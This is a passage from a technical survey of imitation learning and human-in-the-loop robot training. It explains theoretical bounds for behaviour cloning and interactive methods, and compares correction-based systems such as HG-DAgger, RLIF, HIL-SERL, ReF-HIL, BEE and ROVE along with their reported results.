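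Their analysis looks at whole attempts. Until the first disagreement, the learner and a deterministic expert pass through the same states. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them has control, and demonstrations are enough to estimate it. An attempt without a disagreement loses nothing, and an attempt with one loses at most $R$, the range of the total reward. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

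$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the horizon. Suppose the connector task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so $R = 1$, and there are a million candidate policies. About 1,400 demonstrations then guarantee, with 95% confidence, a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether an attempt lasts 300 decisions or 600.

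This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which doubling the horizon more than tripled the expected number of wrong steps, but that calculation held the error rate per decision fixed. If one network makes every decision, longer demonstrations also give it more examples, so its error rate can fall. Where the rate doesn't fall because the examples within a demonstration are too alike, the errors cluster in a few attempts, and several errors in one attempt count as only one failure.

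If the reward instead counts good steps, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can generally do better than this linear rate for a given number of attempts, even if the learner can query the expert and $\mu$ is only 1.

Their most important assumption is that $\Pi$ contains the expert, which is easy to violate when the expert is a person. An operator who feels the plug catch may react to the force, while the network receives only a camera image in which nothing has changed, so no setting of its parameters reproduces the operator. Foster and colleagues note that if the best available policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of decisions, cloning can have a loss on the order of $RH\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ that no amount of data removes. With 0.1% disagreement, 300 decisions, and reward for each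 good step, that is 90 steps again. Ross and colleagues' bound replaces $R$ with $\mu$ and would give 1.5 steps, provided the mismatch is no worse in the states the learner reaches. So people are most likely to need interaction when the policy they are training can't fully copy them, a case the main theorem doesn't cover.

The result also assumes that the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as nearly all practical policies do. If each time step has its own policy, longer demonstrations don't give any single policy more examples, and DAgger can again do better if mistakes are recoverable.

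The experiments match the theory closely, partly because they were designed to satisfy its assumptions. Foster and colleagues used Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks to the right, and the Atari shooting game BeamRider. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning that always took their top-ranked action. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. As the horizon went from 50 to 500 decisions, with rewards rescaled to keep the expert's total constant, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Walking for 500 steps requires the same skill as walking for 50, so lengthening these tasks did not make them harder.

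In a third task, where a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with sequence length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complicated policy for longer sequences. Many real tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a longer job usually has more distinct parts.

Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and they constructed examples where it does. In one, the expert chooses its first action by a very complicated rule, but any first action is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, though it resembles common situations with many ways to begin and a simple way to fix a poor start.

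### Paying by the answer

Counting whole attempts treats 300 answers about one attempt as a single purchase. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each labelled state instead. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the attempt, asks the expert about that state only, and updates the policy before asking again. After $N_{\text{int}}$ answers, and again assuming a deterministic expert that the policy class contains, its loss relative to the expert is at most about

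$$\frac{\mu H \log B}{N_{\text{int}}},$$

where $B$ is the number of candidate policies. One reason this beats labelling whole attempts is that each answer can influence which state comes up next. With 300 answers at once, the first can't affect the other 299.

Suppose a live answer costs as much as $C$ steps of recorded demonstration. The money for $N_{\text{int}}$ answers would then buy $CN_{\text{int}}/H$ demonstrations, for which Foster and colleagues' bound is about $RH\log B/(CN_{\text{int}})$. STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$.

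Take the connector with a reward for each good step, so $R = 300$, and $\mu = 5$. The break-even price is 60 demonstrated steps, or six seconds of an operator's driving at ten decisions a second. Suppose the budget is 30 demonstrations, or 9,000 steps, and there are a million candidate policies. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for behaviour cloning is 138 wrong steps. The bound for STAGGER depends on the price of an answer:

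| Price of one live answer, in demonstrated steps | Answers the budget buys | Bound on wrong steps | Robot time at one 30-second attempt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 2.3 | 75 hours |
| 10 | 900 | 23 | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 150 | 138 | 1.25 hours |
| 100 | 90 | 230 | 45 minutes |

At a price of 10, interaction improves the guarantee sixfold, but these figures are guarantees, not predictions. The last column shows what running the policy requires, which Li and Zhang don't count. Recording the 30 demonstrations would take 15 minutes. Leaving out the policy runs is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real arm it would make sense to ask about several states per attempt, even if the answers overlap.

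The guarantee is also fragile, because $\mu$ is a maximum over all states and actions. If a wrong movement bends a pin in just one position, $\mu$ can be close to $R$ and the break-even point falls to about one step, even if mistakes elsewhere do little harm. This probably understates the value of asking in practice, since the policy may seldom reach that position.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 1,000 decisions per attempt and trained networks as experts. On several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, STAGGER still seemed worthwhile when an answer cost three times as much as a demonstrated step. These break-even prices are much lower than 60, and human answers could easily cost more.

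Most teams would record some demonstrations before asking a person anything. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER discards every candidate policy that conflicts with the demonstrations, then asks about states that the remaining policies reach. They illustrate the benefit with an agent that walks along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. Occasionally the agent moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step takes it to a rest area, and it stays there unless it knows the way out.

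The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. An agent that learns only by asking keeps falling off the cliff before it reaches useful states. Demonstrations can teach it to walk the edge, and one answer in the rest area then teaches it to leave. Li and Zhang prove that combining the two can take far less expert effort than using either alone on this problem. The advantage was smaller in the MuJoCo tasks. There, the combination did best overall when it had the right share of demonstrations and a live answer counted as two demonstrated steps.

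### Why continuous actions are different

The guarantees for behaviour cloning depend on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible when the action is pressing a button or choosing a word, but continuous actions almost never match exactly. For example, the operator might move the gripper 2 millimetres when the network predicts 2.01. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, gives a simple case in which a learner gets arbitrarily close to the right function but never matches it exactly. The learner's success then depends on whether these small differences stay small.

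Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more demonstrations can fail to be enough even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They construct pairs of systems, each stable on its own and also under its own expert's control. Each expert's reactions would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is in. A policy that copies the reactions therefore risks amplifying its own errors. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

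In these examples, the error during execution is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of decisions. That factor is about 130 after 100 decisions and 2.3 million after 300. The result applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and add at most a fixed amount of randomness. It shows that error can grow this fast, but not that it usually does. Cloning worked well on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

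More elaborate policies can avoid the problem, for example through action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before observing again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth of errors in a system that is stable on its own. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react to its own errors and amplify them, so they die away. Many robot arms are stable in this sense in free motion, because the policy only commands a position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

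The Pitfalls paper proves that if the system is not stable on its own, no method can rule out exponential growth in error from ordinary demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues show that it can be enough to change the data by having the computer randomly disturb the expert's movements during the demonstration and record how the expert responds. They conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated, adaptive queries to an expert. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, enough noise did as well as iterative methods. In the harder Humanoid task, DAgger, an iterative method, could do worse because its early policies moved so badly that the expert was labelling unhelpful states.

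This is probably the best argument against close coupling in this setting. A person who demonstrates under random noise responds to mistakes made by a random generator, not by the learner, so the whole dataset can be ready before training begins. But the theorem assumes an expert who can steady the system after a disturbance. It also covers small errors around the expert's path, and such noise is unlikely to put Mario up against a wall or the cliff-walker in the rest area.

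### What changes when the expert is a person

A more recent result on action chunking also bears on how realistic the theory's experts are. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 per task. They could predict a person's action better from the camera image from ten steps earlier than from the current image. If people acted only on the current state, the current image should have been at least as informative.

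A policy that chose each action from an older image succeeded as often as one that used chunks, so the benefit of chunking on these tasks didn't depend on committing to a sequence of actions or making fewer decisions. On other tasks, delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues found that a chunking policy also acts like a committee of policies with different delays, and that training such a committee explicitly often worked better than chunking. Both improvements came from the same recorded demonstrations, without anyone watching the learner.

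DAgger, by contrast, needs a function $\pi^*(s)$ that returns the right action for a state. If a person's actions depend on what they saw earlier, the label they give an isolated image may differ from what they would do while driving. Santana notes that demonstrators also overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and a policy that copies them perfectly will reproduce these flaws.

Foster and colleagues' analysis of random experts gives some idea of how much inconsistency slows learning. With a random expert, the guaranteed gap between learner and expert shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Interactive methods can't generally avoid this slower rate. The analysis assumes that the policy class contains the expert, including the expert's randomness, and it doesn't cover a person who gets tired, changes their mind about the task,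 or starts to expect the learner's mistakes.

Asking a person for corrections can make the corrections worse. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that when control keeps switching between a policy and a person, as in DAgger's mixed rounds, the system oscillates and the person struggles to give good corrections. It proposes adding noise offline, calibrated to the policy, so that the policy adapts to the expert. Labelling a recording afterwards avoids the switching, but the person then gives commands without feeling or seeing their effect. Li and Zhang mention inconsistent labels as a known problem with this kind of retrospective labelling.

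The experts in Foster and colleagues' and Li and Zhang's experiments were programs that answered instantly and never lost track of the task. With a person, the effort per answer, $C$, includes the time to understand a situation that the learner got into. An isolated question about a jammed plug might take ten seconds, as long as 100 demonstrated steps, which is above the break-even value of 60. After that, the operator understands the situation and can give the next few answers quickly. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short run of corrections may take less effort than separate questions about the same states, but their single value of $C$ for every answer doesn't capture this.

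## How does a correction made in mid-task become training data?

Suppose a learner drives a car while a person beside it holds a second steering wheel. When DAgger gives the learner full control, the computer records how the person turns the second wheel, but that wheel doesn't steer the car. This makes the recorded angles unreliable, because people steer by turning the wheel a little, feeling the car respond and easing off. If the car doesn't respond, they may keep turning, and the computer then records an angle that would have steered the car off the road.

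Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger's mixed rounds have a related problem, in that the repeated switching of control makes the steering seem to lag. Pilots tend to overcorrect when they sense that an aircraft only partly responds to them, and drivers may do the same.

Their alternative is human-gated, meaning the person decides when to step in. The learner drives until the person sees it heading for trouble. The person then takes over completely, steers back to a safe position and returns control. The computer records training pairs only while the person is driving. After each round it adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy.

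Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. They compared HG-DAgger, DAgger and further behaviour cloning. All three started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled moments of human driving and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell from 85% towards 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

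Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The expert took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. In the tests, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for statistical conclusions, and a difference between one and zero could easily be chance. Robotics researchers were nevertheless still using HG-DAgger as a baseline in 2026.

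### What an intervention contains

Suppose the plug-inserting arm tilts the plug at decision 110 and catches it on the rim of the socket at 120. The operator takes over at 135, lifts the plug, straightens it and lets go at 170. HG-DAgger would train on the 35 decisions the operator made, but the rest of the recording also contains information:

| Part of the recording | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
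|---|---|---|
| The learner's actions before the takeover | At least one was a mistake | Most may have been fine, and people react late |
| The moment of takeover | The operator thought the attempt was going badly | Some operators step in sooner than others |
| The operator's actions | A way out of this situation | The operator may fumble at first |
| The handback | The operator thought the learner could continue | The learner may fail again a moment later |
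| Stretches with no takeover | The learner's actions were acceptable | The operator may have been inattentive |

Kelly and colleagues did make some use of the moment of takeover. Their learner was an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and they measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the person stepped in. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. They then started the trained policy in similar road positions with disagreement above and below the threshold, and it had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above. Takeovers therefore carry information about risk, although HG-DAgger doesn't use the threshold to train the policy.

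Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the stretches with no takeover. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar. A person will probably stop it, because they expect a collision and the jar would break. If the jar is plastic, they may not bother. In their model, a person who would take action $a_h$ in state $s$ intervenes with probability

$$\Phi\left(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\right),$$

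where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\hat\pi$ is the person's guess about what the robot will do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. Suppose $c = 1$. If the person's action is worth 2 more than what they expect from the robot, they intervene with probability 84%. If the two are worth the same, the probability is 16%.

The robot has access to neither the values nor the person's guess. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. They can then train one network for the person's policy and another for the person's guess, without a reward. Together the networks have to predict when the person intervened and what they did. After training, the robot runs only the policy network.

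MILE matched or beat five other methods on each of four simulated tasks, using data from 15 attempts per task. But the simulated people decided when to step in using MILE's own formula, so its advantage would be smaller with real operators.

### Copying, weighting or penalising

Training a model to imitate an entire recording, including the mistake, can be worse than not using the recording. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Trained only on successful demonstrations, the model folded a towel in 40% of trials. When they added uncut recordings of both a mistake and the recovery from it, success fell to 0%. Cutting each recording so that it began with the recovery brought success back to 40%.

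Liufu and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, meaning that the policy learns to treat the mistake as a cue for the correction. However, their policy gets input only from the current moment, so a simpler explanation is that it learned to make the mistakes from the raw recordings.

Their full method keeps the mistakes but labels them. Actions that led into trouble get 0, successful and corrective actions get 1, and failed attempts get a value that shrinks towards the end. The policy receives this label as an extra input, which is always set to 1 at run time. They tested the method on towel folding and water pouring while a person disturbed the robot. With 200 recovery recordings per task, average success was 75%, against 20% for the model trained on successes alone. On towel folding, the same data without the labels gave only 20%. These figures come from ten trials per task. With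 just 50 recordings, the labels didn't help, and cutting alone did slightly better.

Another option is to keep the robot's own actions and give the corrections more weight. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), does this while the robot is already at work under supervision. It minimises a weighted imitation loss,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\pi(s_i), a_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the policy and the recorded action, and the weight $w_i$ depends on where the sample falls relative to an intervention. If corrections make up a tenth of the data, giving them a weight of 9 and everything else a weight of 1 makes them half of the total.

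Someone still has to watch the robot constantly, a burden that *Robot Learning on the Job* leaves for future work to reduce. *ARMADA* (2025) adds automatic failure detection and compares its system with Sirius over three rounds of evaluation. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. However, ARMADA's share had more room to fall, because the way it rewinds the robot required more intervention in the first round.

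Imitation, weighted or not, works only if the corrections are worth imitating. A safety driver is right to slam on the brakes just before a crash, but a car that imitates this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that the decision to intervene can be more informative than the actions that follow, because people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it.

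RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to make takeovers rare. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that always leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.9, so the penalty also reaches the earlier actions that caused the problem. The operator's actions go into the data as experience, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

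RLIF depends on people being more likely to intervene when the learner acts badly. Most of the experiments used simulated experts, some of which intervened with 95% probability when the learner's action was clearly worse than a reference. RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants, and the gap widened as the experts got worse at the task. In one set of tests, a person supervised a real robot arm.

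The obvious weakness is that the reward contains nothing about the task itself. An arm that holds the plug still above the socket scores a perfect 0 until the operator loses patience, and a learner may find other ways to avoid intervention without getting better at the job. HIL-SERL, the system that trained arms to assemble computer parts, uses a task reward instead:

| Method | The takeover | The operator's actions | The learner's own actions |
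|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Starts the recording of labels | Imitates them | Leaves them out |
| Sirius | Helps set the sample weights | Imitates them with extra weight | Imitates them with other weights |
| RLIF | Penalises the step before it | Uses them as experience | Uses them as experience |
| HIL-SERL | Gives it no reward or penalty | Uses them as experience, with extra sampling | Uses them as experience |

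### HIL-SERL from start to finish

Training a new task with HIL-SERL takes five steps:

1. The operator moves the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which usually takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images learns to recognise success, generally with over 95% accuracy, and supplies a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
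2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The arm practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.
4. The computer stores the operator's corrections in both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for practice data. The policy's own steps go only into the second.
5. The training process, which runs alongside, draws half of each batch from one buffer and half from the other.

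The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, or able to learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, such as those of the operator or an older version of the policy. For each stored step, it updates its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ from the reward and the discounted value of the next move, as before. This time, however, the next move is the one the current policy would make rather than the best one available. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to favour actions with higher estimates, while keeping some randomness so that the arm keeps exploring.

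Drawing half of each batch from the demonstration buffer has much the same effect as Sirius's weights. If that buffer contains 3,000 steps and the other contains 30,000, each step in the smaller buffer comes up ten times as often. But frequent sampling doesn't force the policy to imitate the operator. If the operator took a detour and the arm finds a shorter route, discounting gives the shorter route a higher value.

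Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. Long takeovers that finish the task can make the algorithm overestimate values, especially early in training. If the arm jams the plug and the operator spends 50 decisions freeing and inserting it, the recording contains a jam followed by success, and a network with little training may value jams too highly. RLIF would have penalised the step before the rescue, but HIL-SERL applies no such penalty.

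The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, and fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms. For most of them, Luo and colleagues trained an HG-DAgger policy on the same number of attempts and a similar amount of intervention, then tested both policies 100 times. Some of the results were:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds to finish, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL |
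|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 and 4.2 |
| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |

The imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time, averaged over all the tasks. The gap between that rate and a hundred successes in a row is far too large to be chance, although a hundred successes are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which could matter in a factory.

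The average includes two tasks on which the baseline was ordinary behaviour cloning, because correcting the robot mid-task was impractical. One was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a movement so fast that HIL-SERL also trained without live corrections, using 30 demonstrations and the robot's own practice.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether extra demonstrations could replace the corrections. They trained with 200 demonstrations and no corrections on three tasks. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the arm failed every time on all three. The value of corrections therefore varied greatly between tasks, even with the same algorithm.

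The intervention rate, the share of time steps under human control, fell to zero on the representative tasks plotted. Takeovers were long at first, then became shorter and rarer. The rate didn't fall consistently with HG-DAgger. The rate can also fall because the operator becomes more tolerant, so the final tests without an operator are better evidence that the policy improved.

### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

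Later groups have had much less success with HIL-SERL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a separate team at Tsinghua University, adapted the public code to their own robot. They gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and then tested the final policies 60 times per task:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
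| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

This reverses the original ranking of HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. Training time may explain part of the reversal. ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, and if the baselines ran for about as long, HIL-SERL trained for much less time than the 2.5 hours its inventors spent on USB insertion. The robot, cameras and operators were also different. The 60 tests measure how reliable each finished policy was, but not how much the result would vary if the team trained it again.

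In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested HIL-SERL on two tasks, hanging up a snack packet and placing a simulated bowl. It had a 0% success rate on both, and the operator had to stay in control over 90% of the time. HIL-SERL probably failed because it had to learn its policy from scratch, while BEE started from a pretrained vision-language-action model. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 70 practice attempts on tasks that last 30 to 60 seconds, which they acknowledge is far too few for a new policy. In the original HIL-SERL work, the policies completed nearly all tasks in less than ten seconds, so an hour of training contained many more attempts.

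These results suggest that HIL-SERL's success depended on short tasks, enough practice time and perhaps skilled operators, though they don't refute the original results. The newer systems are designed to learn more from each correction.

### When the correction itself is poor

ReF-HIL uses human actions as a guide for finding good actions. It first learns a separate set of values and a reference policy from successful human experience. If the main value estimate for a reference action falls below this human-derived value, training raises the estimate. Training doesn't penalize estimates above the human-derived value, so the arm can still discover better actions.

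ReF-HIL then uses interventions to adjust the values of other actions. It trains the network to rank the arm's last actions before each takeover (up to ten, or one second of movement) below the reference action. If the operator makes a brief correction and hands back control, the system uses the correction for this ranking and as an example of human action. It adds the takeover to the successful experience only if the operator continues to a successful finish. The operator can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the system then gives it the value of never succeeding.

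The other part of ReF-HIL is a "fence" around actions similar to those people have taken. A network learns a score $H(s,a)$ that is high near human actions, and the fence encloses the set

$$\{a : H(s,a) \ge 0.9\,H(s,a_{\text{ref}})\},$$

where $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference action. Outside the fence, training pulls the policy back towards the reference. Inside it, the policy can choose whatever has the highest estimated value. When the team added a penalty for departing from the reference even inside the fence, cable routing reached 45% success after about 70 minutes instead of 90%. That comparison used one training run of each version.

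The fence doesn't always help. On the gear task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the length of an attempt. Luo and colleagues suggest that the task needed only small adjustments, so inconsistent human corrections restricted the arm without much reducing the exploration it had to do.

BEE sets a separate limit for each dimension of movement, because an operator may correct one joint the same way every time and another almost at random. The pretrained model proposes a movement and stays unchanged throughout. A small network learns to adjust the proposal. Another network, the correction model, predicts how a person would have changed the same proposal, along with the spread $\sigma_i$ of human corrections in each dimension. Training then looks for high-value movements that satisfy

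$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the adjusted movement, $\hat a$ is the predicted human correction, $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit. In a phone-charging task, the spread varied about threefold across the seven joints of the arm that people corrected. The same deviation therefore counted about nine times as much on the most consistent joint as on the least consistent one.

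BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average over four tasks, compared with 38.8% for the unadapted model. RLT, which also learns from corrections but treats all dimensions alike, reached 57.5%, and DSRL, which cannot use corrections, reached 42.1%. RLT is the more informative comparison, although Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version because no public code existed. On phone charging, RLT eventually reached 96.7%, but it needed about three times as much practice data. BEE also required substantial human effort, with people in control for 65% of the training steps in a cloth-aligning task.

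Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model on DAgger-style corrections, and its success rate at phone charging fell from 90% to 63.3%.

*ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots led by XPENG Robotics, found the same problem with HG-DAgger. The trained policy performed worse than its starting policy on both tasks and often moved hesitantly. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled the robot's whole body and both hands through motion capture. When they took over, their posture never quite matched the robot's, and they couldn't feel what it was touching. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating or pulling a hand back, and HG-DAgger trained the policy to copy this as if it were expert behaviour.

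ROVE therefore splits the operator's part of the recording into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, which begins once the task is clearly advancing again. Each ordinary step costs 1 point. A failed attempt costs 500, and so does the end of the adaptation stage. A value network learns from these scores, but it leans towards the better outcomes in the data. Its loss is

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\right|(\hat V - V)^2,$$

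where $V$ is the network's estimate, $\hat V$ is the value calculated from the recording, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. Suppose that half the recordings from some state are worth −100 and half −300. Ordinary averaging, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.5$, gives −200. With $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate is −120, much closer to what a good recovery achieves. The robot's policy then learns which movements did better than the network expected, and at run time ROVE steers it towards those.

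Over three rounds of practice and intervention, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* also tested where the penalty should go, using a version that looked further ahead than the standard one. Moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover lowered success at erasing from 65% to 50%. This suggests that RLIF's penalty just before the takeover may be badly placed when operators fumble, because their first movements then count as part of a good recovery. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference is three trials out of 20.

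### Recording the reason for a correction

All of these methods have to infer the operator's objection from movements. If someone lifts a mug away from a coffee machine, they may have wanted to avoid the machine, keep the mug upright or reach the tray from another side. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) asks the operator to explain the correction in a sentence as well as demonstrate it.

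A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, reads the explanation and picks out the relevant objects in the camera image. The system tracks them as sets of points in space. The model then writes a short program that calculates a cost,

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}}).$$

The gate is 1 when the correction applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, such as too little clearance from the machine. The task term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards progress so that the robot doesn't avoid the machine by abandoning the coffee task.

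The program can be checked against the recording. The gated correction cost should be higher on average before the takeover than during the operator's correction or, if the robot carried on, after the handback. It should also have been high enough to trigger before the operator stepped in. If the program fails these checks, the model revises it. Passing them rules out explanations that conflict with what the operator did, but doesn't prove that the program captured what the operator meant.

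When the robot is later in a similar situation, its pretrained policy proposes several movements. The system predicts where each would take the tracked points and carries out the one with the lowest cost. The policy's parameters never change, so the correction works as a reusable rule rather than another example to imitate.

On three real tasks, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Bahety and colleagues report 5 to 8 corrections per task in their introduction, but 3 to 6 in their description of the real-robot experiments. In simulation, the system learned to place a mug in a coffee machine with 84% success after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many.

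Bahety and colleagues also tested how well one correction transfers. After a single lesson about the machine's steam handle, the system prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. They had steered the robot towards the handle each time, so the test shows that the system can recognise and avoid a known fault, but not how often the fault would occur. The method works only if the pretrained policy proposes at least one good movement. Because its cost functions describe positions in space, it can't directly learn a correction about force, such as pressing a plug less hard.

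## How can a person teach by scoring or comparing behaviour?

To correct a robot in mid-task, an operator has to be able to control it, and some behaviour is too hard to control by hand. Hardly anyone could steer the joints of a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, but most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this to sports coaching, where a coach usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback. People can give a learner their judgements by scoring its behaviour, known as evaluative feedback, or by choosing the better of two pieces of behaviour, known as preference comparisons.

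### Predicting approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, turned scoring into a prediction problem. In their method, TAMER, a person watches the learner and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER trains a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict how much the person would approve of action $a$ in state $s$, and the learner then chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

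The learner's only reward is the person's approval, which it learns to predict. This is supervised learning, as in Crayons, with approval in place of a label for skin. The person also controls what the learner tries. If they keep disapproving of the action it chooses, that action's predicted approval eventually drops below another's, and the learner switches.

Timing is the main difficulty. One of Knox and Stone's test problems was Mountain Car, in which a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time anyone reacted to one action, others had followed. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press refers to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments in that window equally likely. An action's credit is the probability that the press was about it. For a press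 that comes just as an action ends, the credits are:

| Action | Time before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | None | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Suppose the model had predicted approval of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the three actions that get credit. Weighted by credit, its prediction for the press is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.375 \times 0.2 + 0.375 \times 0 = 0.175$. The person pressed "approve", which counts as 1, so the error is 0.825. If the model stores a separate number for each state and action, and the step size is 0.1, the three predictions rise by $0.1 \times 0.825$ times their credit, or about 0.021, 0.031 and 0.031. One press changes little, and some of its credit goes to the wrong actions. But over many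 presses, an action that people approve of receives more credit than the actions that happen to come just before or after it.

When the person pressed nothing, TAMER didn't update the model, because the person might have stopped paying attention or might already be satisfied.

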